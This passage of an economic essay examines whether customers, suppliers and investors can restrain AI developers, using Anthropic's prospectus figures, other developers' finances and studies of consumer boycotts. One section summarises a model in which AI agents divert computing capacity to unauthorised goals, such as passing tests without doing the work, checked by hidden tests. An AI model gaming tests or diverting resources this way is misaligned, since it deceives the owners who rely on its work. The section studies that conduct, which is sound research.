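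Opinion on which of these is more likely has shifted as the industry has changed. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, Noah Smith recalls wondering in late 2025 whether AI would become vital but barely profitable, like solar power or airlines. A few months later, after Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, he thought large profits for Anthropic and OpenAI more likely. He reasoned that if attackers use the best model, defenders have to buy one at least as good, and that the same could happen in other contests, such as litigation, fraud prevention, advertising and financial trading. But he said Google and Chinese developers might still catch up and drive profits down.

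If Smith is right about contests, contests also change what customers can do. A bank that needs the best available model to keep hackers out can switch between two leading developers if their models are equally good, but it can't leave both, so it has little leverage over a practice they share.

Drago and Laine think the curse would be stronger with AI than with oil, partly because nobody can run out of AI. But competition works against this, because a model loses much of its value when a rival releases a stronger or cheaper one, whereas finding better oil doesn't make existing barrels worth less. A developer with close rivals therefore keeps needing money to build its next model. So the curse fits a developer with a lasting lead much better than an industry where several firms stay close together.

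### Dependence on suppliers instead of consumers

A holder inside a closed loop depends on fewer parties, but some of them matter far more than any subscriber did. If the chip maker in the example stops dealing with it, the holder loses 40 of its income and all of its chips. Real supply chains have companies in the chip maker's position. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that manufacturers need to produce the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips designed by others.

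In the discussion of his essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, Davidson and several commenters debated how much power companies such as ASML would have. They imagined a company called OpenBrain that reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, about six months before its rivals. Davidson thought ASML could drive a hard bargain because it has a near monopoly and could wait six months to work with the runner-up if it disliked OpenBrain's terms. One commenter replied that OpenBrain could steal ASML's data, buy the company, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for OpenBrain. Davidson doubted the theft would succeed, since ASML already guards against hackers by keeping data offline and in its employees' heads. He also thought replacing ASML would take many months, because its factories were built from many years of its suppliers'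 output.

Davidson conceded that ASML would lose its best threat, which is to wait for the runner-up, if OpenBrain could hold back every other developer for years. A supplier's power therefore depends on competition among AI holders, as a customer's does.

The argument was about who would get the profits. A supplier with this much power will normally use it to ask for a higher price, and may sell to a developer that harms outsiders as readily as to any other. Consumers can't easily push a maker of chip machines to do otherwise, because they buy nothing from it. Governments can, and the United States already restricts exports of AI chips for national security reasons. So even if the holder depends on its suppliers more than it ever did on the public, that dependence protects outsiders only when a supplier's government, or perhaps its investors, decides to use it that way.

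### Could one company do without everybody?

An AI holder that could make everything itself would stop depending on its suppliers as well as its customers. Davidson comes closest to analyzing this case, although he mainly asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world economically without attacking anyone. He called his conclusions tentative and set aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

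Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history, Davidson notes, and when two economies grow at the same rate their relative size stays the same. With AGI, a country could turn output into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

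where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Take k = 0.01 and two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1. After 25 years they produce 4 and 1.3, and after 45 years 20 and 1.8. The larger country's share of their combined output has gone from 67% to 92%, though both followed the same rule. The equation sends the larger country's output to infinity after 50 years, so it can describe only a period of growth before physical limits set in. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

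Davidson then adds conditions one at a time. Countries trade, so a leader with less than half of world output would lose to the rest of the world trading among themselves. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. No country makes everything it needs, but a leader might accept a temporary fall in output to cut itself off, or threaten to do so to get better terms of trade. Finally, other countries can copy what the leader invents by taking apart its products or training their own models on the outputs of its AI. Davidson considers this the most serious objection. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying, against the wishes of its own companies, which would profit from selling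 abroad.

Commenters on LessWrong disputed the last condition. One argued that if AI were speeding up progress a hundredfold in the leading country, people elsewhere would still reverse-engineer its products at human speed, so whatever they learned would be out of date. Davidson answered that other countries would have strong AI too. Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the leader would be, which the growth equation doesn't determine.

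Davidson set out a more demanding path for a single company. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then need to control more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this capital, far more than any company could buy. But if the company began with $1 trillion of robots and factories that could double in number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson had estimated that such capital would double in about a year once AGI arrived, which is far too slow. He later moved the starting point to a time when AI had already improved itself a great deal, which made fast doubling more plausible, but he wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he would still bet against it.

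Ignoring a boycott is much easier than outgrowing the world. A company needs only enough income or savings to carry on without the customers who leave, so Davidson's doubts don't show that market discipline is safe. His reasoning carries over best on the value of a fallback. His leading country gets good terms because it could survive without trade, whether or not it ever stops trading. Similarly, a developer able to make its own chips, even expensively, has less to fear from a chip maker than one that can't. Davidson thinks a company could prevent copying more easily than a country could, because it can make a single decision about what to sell. But a company, unlike a country, is subject to a government, which would have strong reasons to step in if the company were gaining that much industrial power. The company would have to lobby hard and keep enough goodwill to be left alone.

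His figures also allow a rough estimate of how much investors could slow the company. If they refused half of the first $1 trillion, nine monthly doublings would give it $256 trillion, which is too little, so it would need a tenth month. Refusing half the money always delays the company by one doubling, whether that takes a month or a year. The faster a company can grow from its own output, the less investors' refusal slows it down, but even a month's delay may be decisive when a rival is about to catch up.

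Customers also have influence for a limited time. The commenter most confident that a company could outgrow the world expected it to sell popular products, spend the cash on raw materials and labour, and build up its own industry until money became "basically worthless" to it. Even on this account, customers fund the buildup. They could delay it by leaving early enough, but by the time most people saw where the company was heading, it might be too late for this to matter.

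### What the owners would still want

An owner with a self-sufficient company might still want something from other people. The owners Drago and Laine describe want to reach Mars or secure their place in society. If they need land, minerals or launch sites that somebody else owns, they have to buy them, so losing income still hurts. If they already own everything their plans require, more money is of little use to them. Whether the owners of an automated economy would already have everything they need depends on how many there are and how evenly they divide its resources. There would be a good deal of trade and bargaining among a thousand owners, but none if one owner held everything.

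Owners may also want to be admired, and they would lose that admiration if they disgusted their customers. This restrains founders who care what the public thinks, but it has little effect on those who care only about the opinion of a small circle that approves of them.

A stronger reply is based on legitimacy, and Drago and Laine's reasoning allows for it. They say powerful organisations serve people partly because people can vote or revolt, and full automation does not by itself remove this reason. They expect autocratic governments with advanced AI to spot threats early and put down revolts, and they think escaping the curse probably requires democracy. An AI holder in a working democracy would therefore have to worry that angry voters could bring new taxes, an antitrust case or a ban. A boycott could frighten the holder even if the lost revenue was trivial, because it would show politicians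 how many people were angry. But the boycott's effect would then depend on people's votes and would disappear if the government stopped answering to voters.

### Prices that restrain AI agents

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also models how far a market can restrain an actor with goals other than profit, in this case an AI agent. In the model, a firm's owner gives the agent computing capacity, and the agent may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job the test is meant to measure. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

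Prices restrain the agents. If the agents divert a lot of capacity, firms have less useful AI for employees to work with and want fewer employees, so wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer useful AI make each remaining unit of honest AI work more profitable. Since the agents care about profit to some extent, they divert less than they otherwise would. However, diversion also weakens the profit incentive by raising the risk of a disaster that destroys part of every firm's income but does not affect the agents' test scores.

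Pinter also models AI taking over more tasks by lowering the share that need people from 65% to 55% while keeping computing capacity fixed. Output rises by about 5%, wages fall by about 11%, and the share of capacity that agents divert falls from 11.4% to 6.6%. The wage effect weakens because labour matters less, but useful AI work earns more because it can replace people in more tasks, and this second effect is larger in his example. Diversion could rise again if automation led firms to install more capacity. The figures come from illustrative parameters, not measurements of real agents.

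This is not evidence that automation makes AI companies easier to discipline. Pinter assumes that the human owners want profit, so his model can't show what restrains an owner who wants something else. Labour also still earns more than half of output in his most automated case, which is far from an economy without wage earners. In the model, no customer or investor leaves a company over its conduct. He suggests that later work could examine whether firms might switch between AI providers and so punish those whose models divert more.

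Still, his agent resembles a founder who weighs profit against a personal ambition, although Pinter does not make the comparison. In the model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes diverting capacity less rewarding to the agent, but a founder whom nobody can outvote has no owner above them to do this.

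## What company accounts show about dependence on customers and capital

Readers can work out from an AI developer's accounts whose departure would hurt it and roughly how soon, but only some leading developers publish them. Alphabet and Meta do so every quarter, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, published a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic's prospectus, the Form S-1 of 26 October 2026, is the most useful because AI is the company's whole business. Anthropic amended it with newer figures on 2 and 10 November. OpenAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the start-up Safe Superintelligence publish no accounts, so outsiders rely on leaks, interviews and funding announcements.

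| Developer | Who pays for its AI work | Whose exit would hurt | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers pay most current costs; investors supplied the reserve | Large business customers | Revenue could fall within weeks, but the cash would last years |
| OpenAI | Customers, with investors covering large losses | Investors who refuse new money | At the next funding round |
| Alphabet | Advertising and its other businesses | Advertisers and people who use its search engine | Profit would fall within months; survival is not in question |
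| Meta | Advertising | Advertisers and users of its social networks | As for Alphabet |
| xAI, within SpaceX | SpaceX's other businesses, its shareholders and rent from its data centres | Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from it | 90 days after giving notice |
| DeepSeek | Its hedge-fund parent, at least at the start | The parent and the fund's clients | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors alone | Investors who refuse new money | When its cash runs low |

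### Who pays Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic depended mainly on investors. Financial Express (2026) reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion that year, so customers paid about 36% of its operating costs. In the first half of 2026 revenue was $16.29 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so customers paid about 96%.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. Customers had wanted more computing capacity than Anthropic had under contract, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to the extra capacity it bought at short notice. Anthropic warned investors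 that such capacity costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, though none provides more than 10%. At the third-quarter rate, losing all five would cost the company about $4.3 billion in sales a quarter, more than seven times its third-quarter operating loss. In principle, five companies could put as much financial pressure on Anthropic as a boycott by millions of consumers. But large business customers usually leave over price or quality.

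Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut their spending without cancelling. At the end of June, customers had promised Anthropic about $10.8 billion in future payments, less than it earned in the second quarter alone. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering cheaper rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which means giving up most of their power to leave.

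Anthropic reaches many of its customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up 48% of its first-half revenue, up from 11% in 2023. All three also sell computing capacity to Anthropic and develop competing models. If one of them stopped offering Claude, some customers would buy from Anthropic directly, but others would switch to another model on the same marketplace.

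At present Anthropic could partly replace customers who left. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. The first customers to leave would therefore free capacity for others who are waiting, or let the company buy less short-term capacity, which is expensive. A boycott would start to hurt only once it had used up the excess demand. This protection could disappear quickly, because Anthropic has ordered much more capacity and its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

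Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141.1 billion by 30 September and held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). Its operations brought in about $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, according to IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* A company can generate cash while making an operating loss because some costs, such as shares given to employees, use no cash.

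### Why most of the $80.7 billion loss is an accounting change

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Its operating loss, the part that came from daily operations, was $0.7 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) traces $72.4 billion of the net loss to a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares, and similar instruments. The rest also arose outside daily operations.

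*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes notes with a face value of $6.2 billion that Amazon can convert into about 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, or $3.37 a share. At $10 a share, the right to those shares would be worth $18.4 billion. At $83, the price of Anthropic's public offering in November, it was worth about $152.8 billion. Anthropic counts the notes as a debt at their current value, so when its share price rises, the debt grows, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss.

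When Amazon converts its notes, Anthropic gives it new shares rather than cash, which leaves the other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. Anthropic would have to repay in cash only the notes that reached maturity unconverted.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months to September, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes roughly $94.3 billion of that to the non-cash charge. If the share price fell, the debt would shrink and Anthropic would record a gain, so a successful divestment campaign could improve its reported profits. Operating results and cash flow are much better guides to how long the company could do without customers or new investors.

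### How much computing capacity Anthropic has promised to buy

Reporters have put Anthropic's compute commitments at anything from $417 billion to over $900 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different things, but also because Anthropic signed new contracts during 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses one of the middle figures, and *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) breaks it into its parts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) explains two other figures.

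| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements with computing suppliers as of the end of 2025 | UA.News |
| $475 billion | Capacity from six cloud and data-centre companies, without leased chips | Kahn |
| $518 billion | Minimum spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus | IBTimes UK, citing Reuters |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
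| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion plus leased chips | Kahn |
| Up to $807 billion | Firm commitments and possible spending, on differing terms | IBTimes UK, citing MarketWatch |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November | Infobae |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November | dpa-AFX |

The last figure, $900.9 billion, is Anthropic's own and the most complete, but it covers payments up to 2045. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*, about $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Comparing the full amount with this year's revenue therefore makes the company look closer to financial failure than it is.

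Some of the total may never fall due. Of the $895.4 billion in the earlier amendment, about $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approval, leaving roughly $682 billion on firmer terms. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion, outside the total, in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed price. The total also excludes the chips that Anthropic expects from Google between 2028 and 2031, at $125–150 billion, which may be part of those payments.

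Anthropic's firmest commitments are at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It owes this money even if it leaves the capacity idle, and it can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. Payment follows delivery, so a data centre that opens late also delays the bill (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic's deal with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion is much looser, since from March 2027 either company can end it with 90 days' notice.

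### How long the money would last

Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from selling shares to the public in November, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Seven of its suppliers agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. Together with the cash and investments it held in September, and after about half a billion in bankers' fees, Anthropic has roughly $237 billion. That is more than three times the computing bill due in the year to September 2027, 52% of the amount due by the end of 2030, and 26% of the full $900.9 billion bill.

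The commitments are only one side of the calculation, since customers keep paying as well. A rough estimate needs four assumptions, with all money in billions of dollars:

- Revenue stays at the third-quarter rate, which is 68 a year.
- Partner fees and marketing take 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents after the cost of serving customers and 66 cents after these expenses too.
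- Salaries and other costs continue at their first-half pace, about 10 a year.
- The computing bill is 70.7 in the first year and then about 117 a year until the end of 2030, if the remaining payments up to that date fall evenly. This includes the computing that serves customers, so the estimate does not charge for it separately.

If a fifth of revenue disappeared because customers objected to something Anthropic had done, the company would lose 13.6 a year in sales, or about 11 after the fees and marketing it would no longer pay for. Its computing bill would stay the same. The table also includes a case in which revenue doubles in October 2027, with and without the loss of a fifth.

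| Case | Annual result to September 2027 | Annual result afterwards | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable revenue | −26 | −72 | Runs out around September 2030 |
| Stable revenue, a fifth gone | −37 | −83 | Runs out around March 2030 |
| Revenue doubles | −26 | −17 | About 156 left at the end of 2030 |
| Revenue doubles, a fifth gone | −37 | −39 | About 73 left at the end of 2030 |

If revenue is otherwise stable, losing a fifth of it shortens the runway by only about six months, from nearly four years to a little under three and a half. Anthropic would have years to find new customers, cut costs or raise money. Even so, $11 billion a year is a lot to give up over one policy. The table counts a departure as a one-off loss, and one that also damaged growth would be more serious.

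Under these assumptions, flat revenue alone would ruin the company. To cover its costs from October 2027, Anthropic would need about $157 billion a year in revenue, 2.3 times the current rate. It could reach that after a little over two more quarters of growth at the third-quarter pace, but growth has been slowing. Amodei made a similar point in February 2026, before Anthropic had signed many of these contracts. According to IBTimes Australia, he said that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion, nothing could save him from bankruptcy. That is also a shortfall of a fifth, but the company in his example has already bought as much capacity as its expected revenue can support, whereas Anthropic still had a large reserve in 2026.

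The estimate is sensitive to the conditional commitments. If the conditional 24% never fell due after the first year, Anthropic would reach the end of 2030 with about $68 billion on stable revenue, or $21 billion after losing a fifth of it. The estimate leaves out the Google chips not counted in the total, which would shorten the runway, and about $15 billion in available bank credit, which would lengthen it slightly. It also assumes, optimistically, that Anthropic hires nobody new even if revenue doubles.

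Suppliers may also lend Anthropic money. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that it can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to the chip company Broadcom. In the stable-revenue case, this would cover about seven months of losses, slightly more than Anthropic would lose if a fifth of its customers left. But the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would raise annual interest on the full $42 billion from $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion. Customers who left could therefore increase Anthropic's borrowing costs even if no investor shared their objection.

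Long contracts may also be less rigid than they look. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* quotes Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their cloud bills, as almost certain that Anthropic and Amazon will renegotiate their ten-year agreement before it ends. Amazon, Google and Broadcom would probably rather accept later payments than see Anthropic fail, because all three would lose money if it did. After the listing, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.6%. Google had also promised to pay the rent or a termination fee on one $19 billion lease if Anthropic became insolvent. Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to pay for equipment it leases.

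If customers left in large numbers, Anthropic's suppliers might keep it alive, and in return they could ask for cheaper shares, exclusive access to its models or a say in its plans. The customers would have made Anthropic less independent without gaining control over what it did next. Two of those suppliers, Google and Amazon, compete with Anthropic, so their demands might have nothing to do with the conduct that drove the customers away.

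### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI still relies on investors to cover large losses. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, its losses deepened while Anthropic made its small second-quarter profit, and OpenAI raised its planned computing spending to around $750 billion through 2030. Anthropic has disclosed commitments of $452 billion for roughly the same period, but these are contracts, while OpenAI's figure is a plan.

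Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) reported that OpenAI expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of that year's projected revenue. If most of that loss were in cash, OpenAI would need nearly as much from investors in that one year as Anthropic raised in its public share offering, the largest on record. OpenAI has probably revised the forecast since, but its direction matters more here than its exact size.

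On those figures, revenue would be about $99 billion. If a fifth of it disappeared and costs did not change, the loss would grow from $74 billion to about $94 billion. Losing those customers would hurt OpenAI mainly by making investors doubt that it would ever earn back their money. A few investors who refused to contribute could do more damage, and sooner. OpenAI has put off its public listing until 2027, so until then it has to persuade private investors, who can ask for conditions before they pay.

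### Developers whose money comes from other businesses

As with Alphabet's Gemini, a boycott of Meta's AI models would matter only if it spread to the advertising business. Meta took in about $165 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising, and made a profit of about $62 billion. If Meta lost a fifth of its advertising, its revenue would fall by about $33 billion a year, which is over half of its 2024 profit, before any cost savings. Any board would take that seriously, but the company would not be close to running out of money. Alphabet is larger and in a similar position, with a profit of about $100 billion that year.

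Alphabet also earns money when customers choose a rival. A business that leaves Gemini for Claude pays Anthropic, which pays Google for computing capacity. Google also owns part of Anthropic. A customer who switches in protest can therefore reduce Google's earnings, but by less than the price of the lost subscription.

SpaceX has the same kind of link to Anthropic, and in its case the customer could leave abruptly. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on the first deal, under which Anthropic, a competitor, pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to use data centres through May 2029. Later agreements raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX would lose less revenue if all of xAI's own subscribers left than if Anthropic did. Anthropic would have to find replacement capacity before it left, and SpaceX could likewise cut it off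 at 90 days' notice, so each could hurt the other. SpaceX also has income from rocket launches and satellite internet, and its listing raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so losing Anthropic's rent would probably not threaten its survival soon.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a 2024 interview, Liang said money had never been an obstacle for DeepSeek, but getting advanced chips was. If that is still true, customers have almost no influence on DeepSeek when they stop paying for its models. High-Flyer's clients have a little influence, because the fund earns fees on their money, but they invest for the returns and may ignore what DeepSeek does. Outside shareholders would gain influence only while DeepSeek wanted more of their money. DeepSeek does not publish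 accounts, so outsiders cannot check how much of its spending High-Flyer still covers.

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of dependence on investors. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build superintelligence without first selling other products. By 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had no customers. If it spent a hypothetical $1 billion a year, it could go up to three years before investors could force it to change by refusing new money. A commercial developer, by contrast, would see signs of customers' objections in its monthly revenue.

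### How a board would weigh the loss

Company accounts can help estimate how much money a customer protest would cost a developer, but they can't show whether its directors would accept the loss. Losing a fifth of its revenue would cost Anthropic about $11 billion a year, and it would still have to pay for the computing it had reserved for those customers. That computing cost about 15 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2026, so the freed capacity would be worth around $2 billion a year if Anthropic could use it as productively for research. The net loss would be about $9 billion a year. By the rule in the section on formal reasoning, a board that values money fully should change course if the disputed conduct is worth less than that to it and the customers would return. The accounts don't show how much the conduct is worth to the board or how much weight the board gives to money.

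The filings contain a few hints about that weight. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. This may mean they care less about their own wealth than most founders do, but it could also make them care more about the share price, since a higher price would give them more to donate. Anthropic also estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic may have had trouble identifying those customers, or it may have been reluctant to lose them.

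After the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He said a stronger financial position strengthened this resolve. If he means it, the company's $237 billion reserve would help it refuse customers who want a more powerful model released early. It would equally help the company refuse customers who want it to stop doing something dangerous.

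## Studies of consumer boycotts, from consumer brands to ChatGPT

Researchers have recorded what managers of older companies did when boycotting customers left or threatened to. Their findings offer some evidence of whether directors would change course to keep customers, which company accounts don't show. A boycott can cut sales without changing a firm's conduct, or change that conduct with little effect on sales.

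### Effects on sales

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", buying Goya products to support the company. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that the buycott outweighed the boycott. Goya's sales rose by 22% for two weeks, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, and there was no strong boycott effect in heavily Democratic ones. Latino customers, the core of Goya's business, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

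The data came from 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023), the researchers adjusted for prices, holidays, seasons and the pandemic. News coverage had suggested a very different outcome. Of more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, only 18 mentioned the buycott.

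Goya was an unusually hard company to boycott. Only 7% of American households regularly bought its products and so could stop buying them, while any shopper could join a "buycott" by buying a can of beans in support. Some products, such as its Adobo seasoning, also had no close substitute. ChatGPT, by contrast, has so many users that a boycott has plenty of people to recruit and a buycott has fewer newcomers to attract.

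Bud Light shows that a boycott can do lasting damage. In April 2023 its American brewer, Anheuser-Busch, sent a personalised can to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservative drinkers stopped buying the beer. The researchers who studied Goya found that Bud Light's sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. Many of the offended people were regular customers, who could easily switch to similar beers on the same shelf at a similar price. People also drink beer in front of their friends, whereas others rarely see which brand of beans a family buys, and Tuchman suggests that boycotts may have larger effects on products that others can see.

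Brayden King, who studies social movements and companies, says in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Shoppers tend to stick to their habits, and many boycotters were never customers. An animal-rights activist who boycotts KFC, for example, probably didn't eat much fried chicken before. Tuchman's data on a boycott of Spotify, the music-streaming service, showed that it kept gaining subscribers. Bud Light seems to be the exception to this pattern.

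### Why firms give way

Even if boycotts rarely reduce sales, firms sometimes concede to them. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied American boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Firms were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputations had recently declined. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by threatening reputations.

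His later study of the same period covered 133 boycotts and 177 firms, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). About 25% of the boycotts won a concession. But newspapers rarely report boycotts that attract little notice, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably much lower.

The later study, King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), distinguished two kinds of pressure. Market disruption threatens a firm's ability to raise and use money, and King measured it by the fall in the firm's share price. Mediated disruption reaches the firm through others, mainly the press. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. A company worth $100 billion would therefore lose about $4 billion in market value after five days of coverage, even if every customer kept buying.

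An earlier study by King and Sarah Soule found something similar for protests in general. They analysed 342 protests covered by The New York Times. BYU News reports that share prices fell by a tenth of a percent for each paragraph the newspaper printed. The size of the protest made no difference, and boycotts had no more effect than other protests. These results may overstate the effect of press coverage, because journalists write more about worse conduct and investors may be reacting to the conduct itself.

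King found that firms with slack resources, meaning more than they needed for current operations, suffered less market disruption. This bears directly on AI developers with large reserves and agrees with the runway arithmetic. But he measured disruption by share prices, so the finding doesn't show that firms with slack concede less often. Even the richest firms in his sample depended on customers.

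Some concessions cost firms much more than others. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had condemned as racist, and said it would spend 35% more with minority businesses. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows the group considered immoral, the company bought newspaper advertisements defending its support for traditional values. McDonnell and King describe a related tactic, in which a firm publicises its good values without acknowledging the boycott or accepting the boycotters' claims.

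Unanue did not apologise for his remarks about Trump. Tuchman notes that Goya is a private family company, so its chief executive can speak without trouble from shareholders or a board. That may be too strong, because news outlets reported in January 2021 that Goya's board had restricted his public statements after he disputed the result of the presidential election. If those reports are right, his fellow owners restrained him, which his customers had not managed to do.

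Anheuser-Busch made some concessions after the Bud Light boycott. Two marketing executives went on leave, and the chief executive said the company had never meant to take part in a divisive discussion, but many drinkers still stayed away. This suggests that a firm may win back much less revenue by conceding than it lost. Managers at other firms may have learned to avoid such controversies, a real effect of exit that studies of boycotted firms will miss.

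### Tesla and an owner who accepts the loss

Tesla lost far more customers over its chief executive's politics than Goya did. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), Kenneth Gillingham and three Yale colleagues studied monthly car registrations by county. They estimated that, without Elon Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 1–1.26 million more vehicles in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, or 67–83% more than it did. They also estimated that his activities raised other carmakers' sales of electric and hybrid vehicles by 17–22%.

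These figures depend on how well the researchers separated Musk's politics from other things that made Tesla less attractive in Democratic areas, such as new electric models from rivals. But even half the estimated loss would be very large. Most of the loss came from individual buyers who chose another car, and organised protests at Tesla showrooms began only in 2025.

Musk's conduct changed a little. In April 2025, on the day Tesla reported a 71% fall in quarterly profit, he told investors he would spend much less time on his work for the Trump administration. This may have been a response to market pressure, but the law already limited his appointment to 130 days a year. In July he announced he was founding a political party.

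Tesla could afford the loss. It had about $36 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2024, and investors valued it largely for the self-driving cars and robots they expected it to sell later. In November 2025, about three-quarters of the votes cast by shareholders supported a new pay package for Musk that could be worth up to $1 trillion, and in December the share price reached a record. Investors evidently cared more about the products Musk might build than about the customers he had driven away.

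Musk also bore only part of the cost. He owned roughly 13% of Tesla's shares in 2025, so if his politics reduced the firm's value by $6 billion, his own shares lost about $0.8 billion and other shareholders lost the rest. In the rule from the section on formal reasoning, a holder concedes when the money lost, weighted by how much the holder values money, exceeds the value of the conduct. For someone who controls a firm but owns only a fraction of it, the loss has to be multiplied by that fraction first:

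v × s × (money lost) > B

Here s is the controller's share of the firm. Someone who owned all of Tesla and valued money fully would give up political activity if it was worth less than $6 billion to them. With a 13% stake, they would give it up only if it was worth less than about $0.8 billion. Customers therefore have less influence over a controller with a small stake than over a sole owner, even when the firm loses the same number of sales. Pay that depends on the share price partly offsets this by increasing the controller's stake.

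### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI developer so far, began before the Pentagon deal that made it famous. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The organisers say one of their first Instagram posts got 20 million views. In February 2026 the campaign had a little over 17,000 signed pledges from people who had cancelled their subscriptions or promised to.

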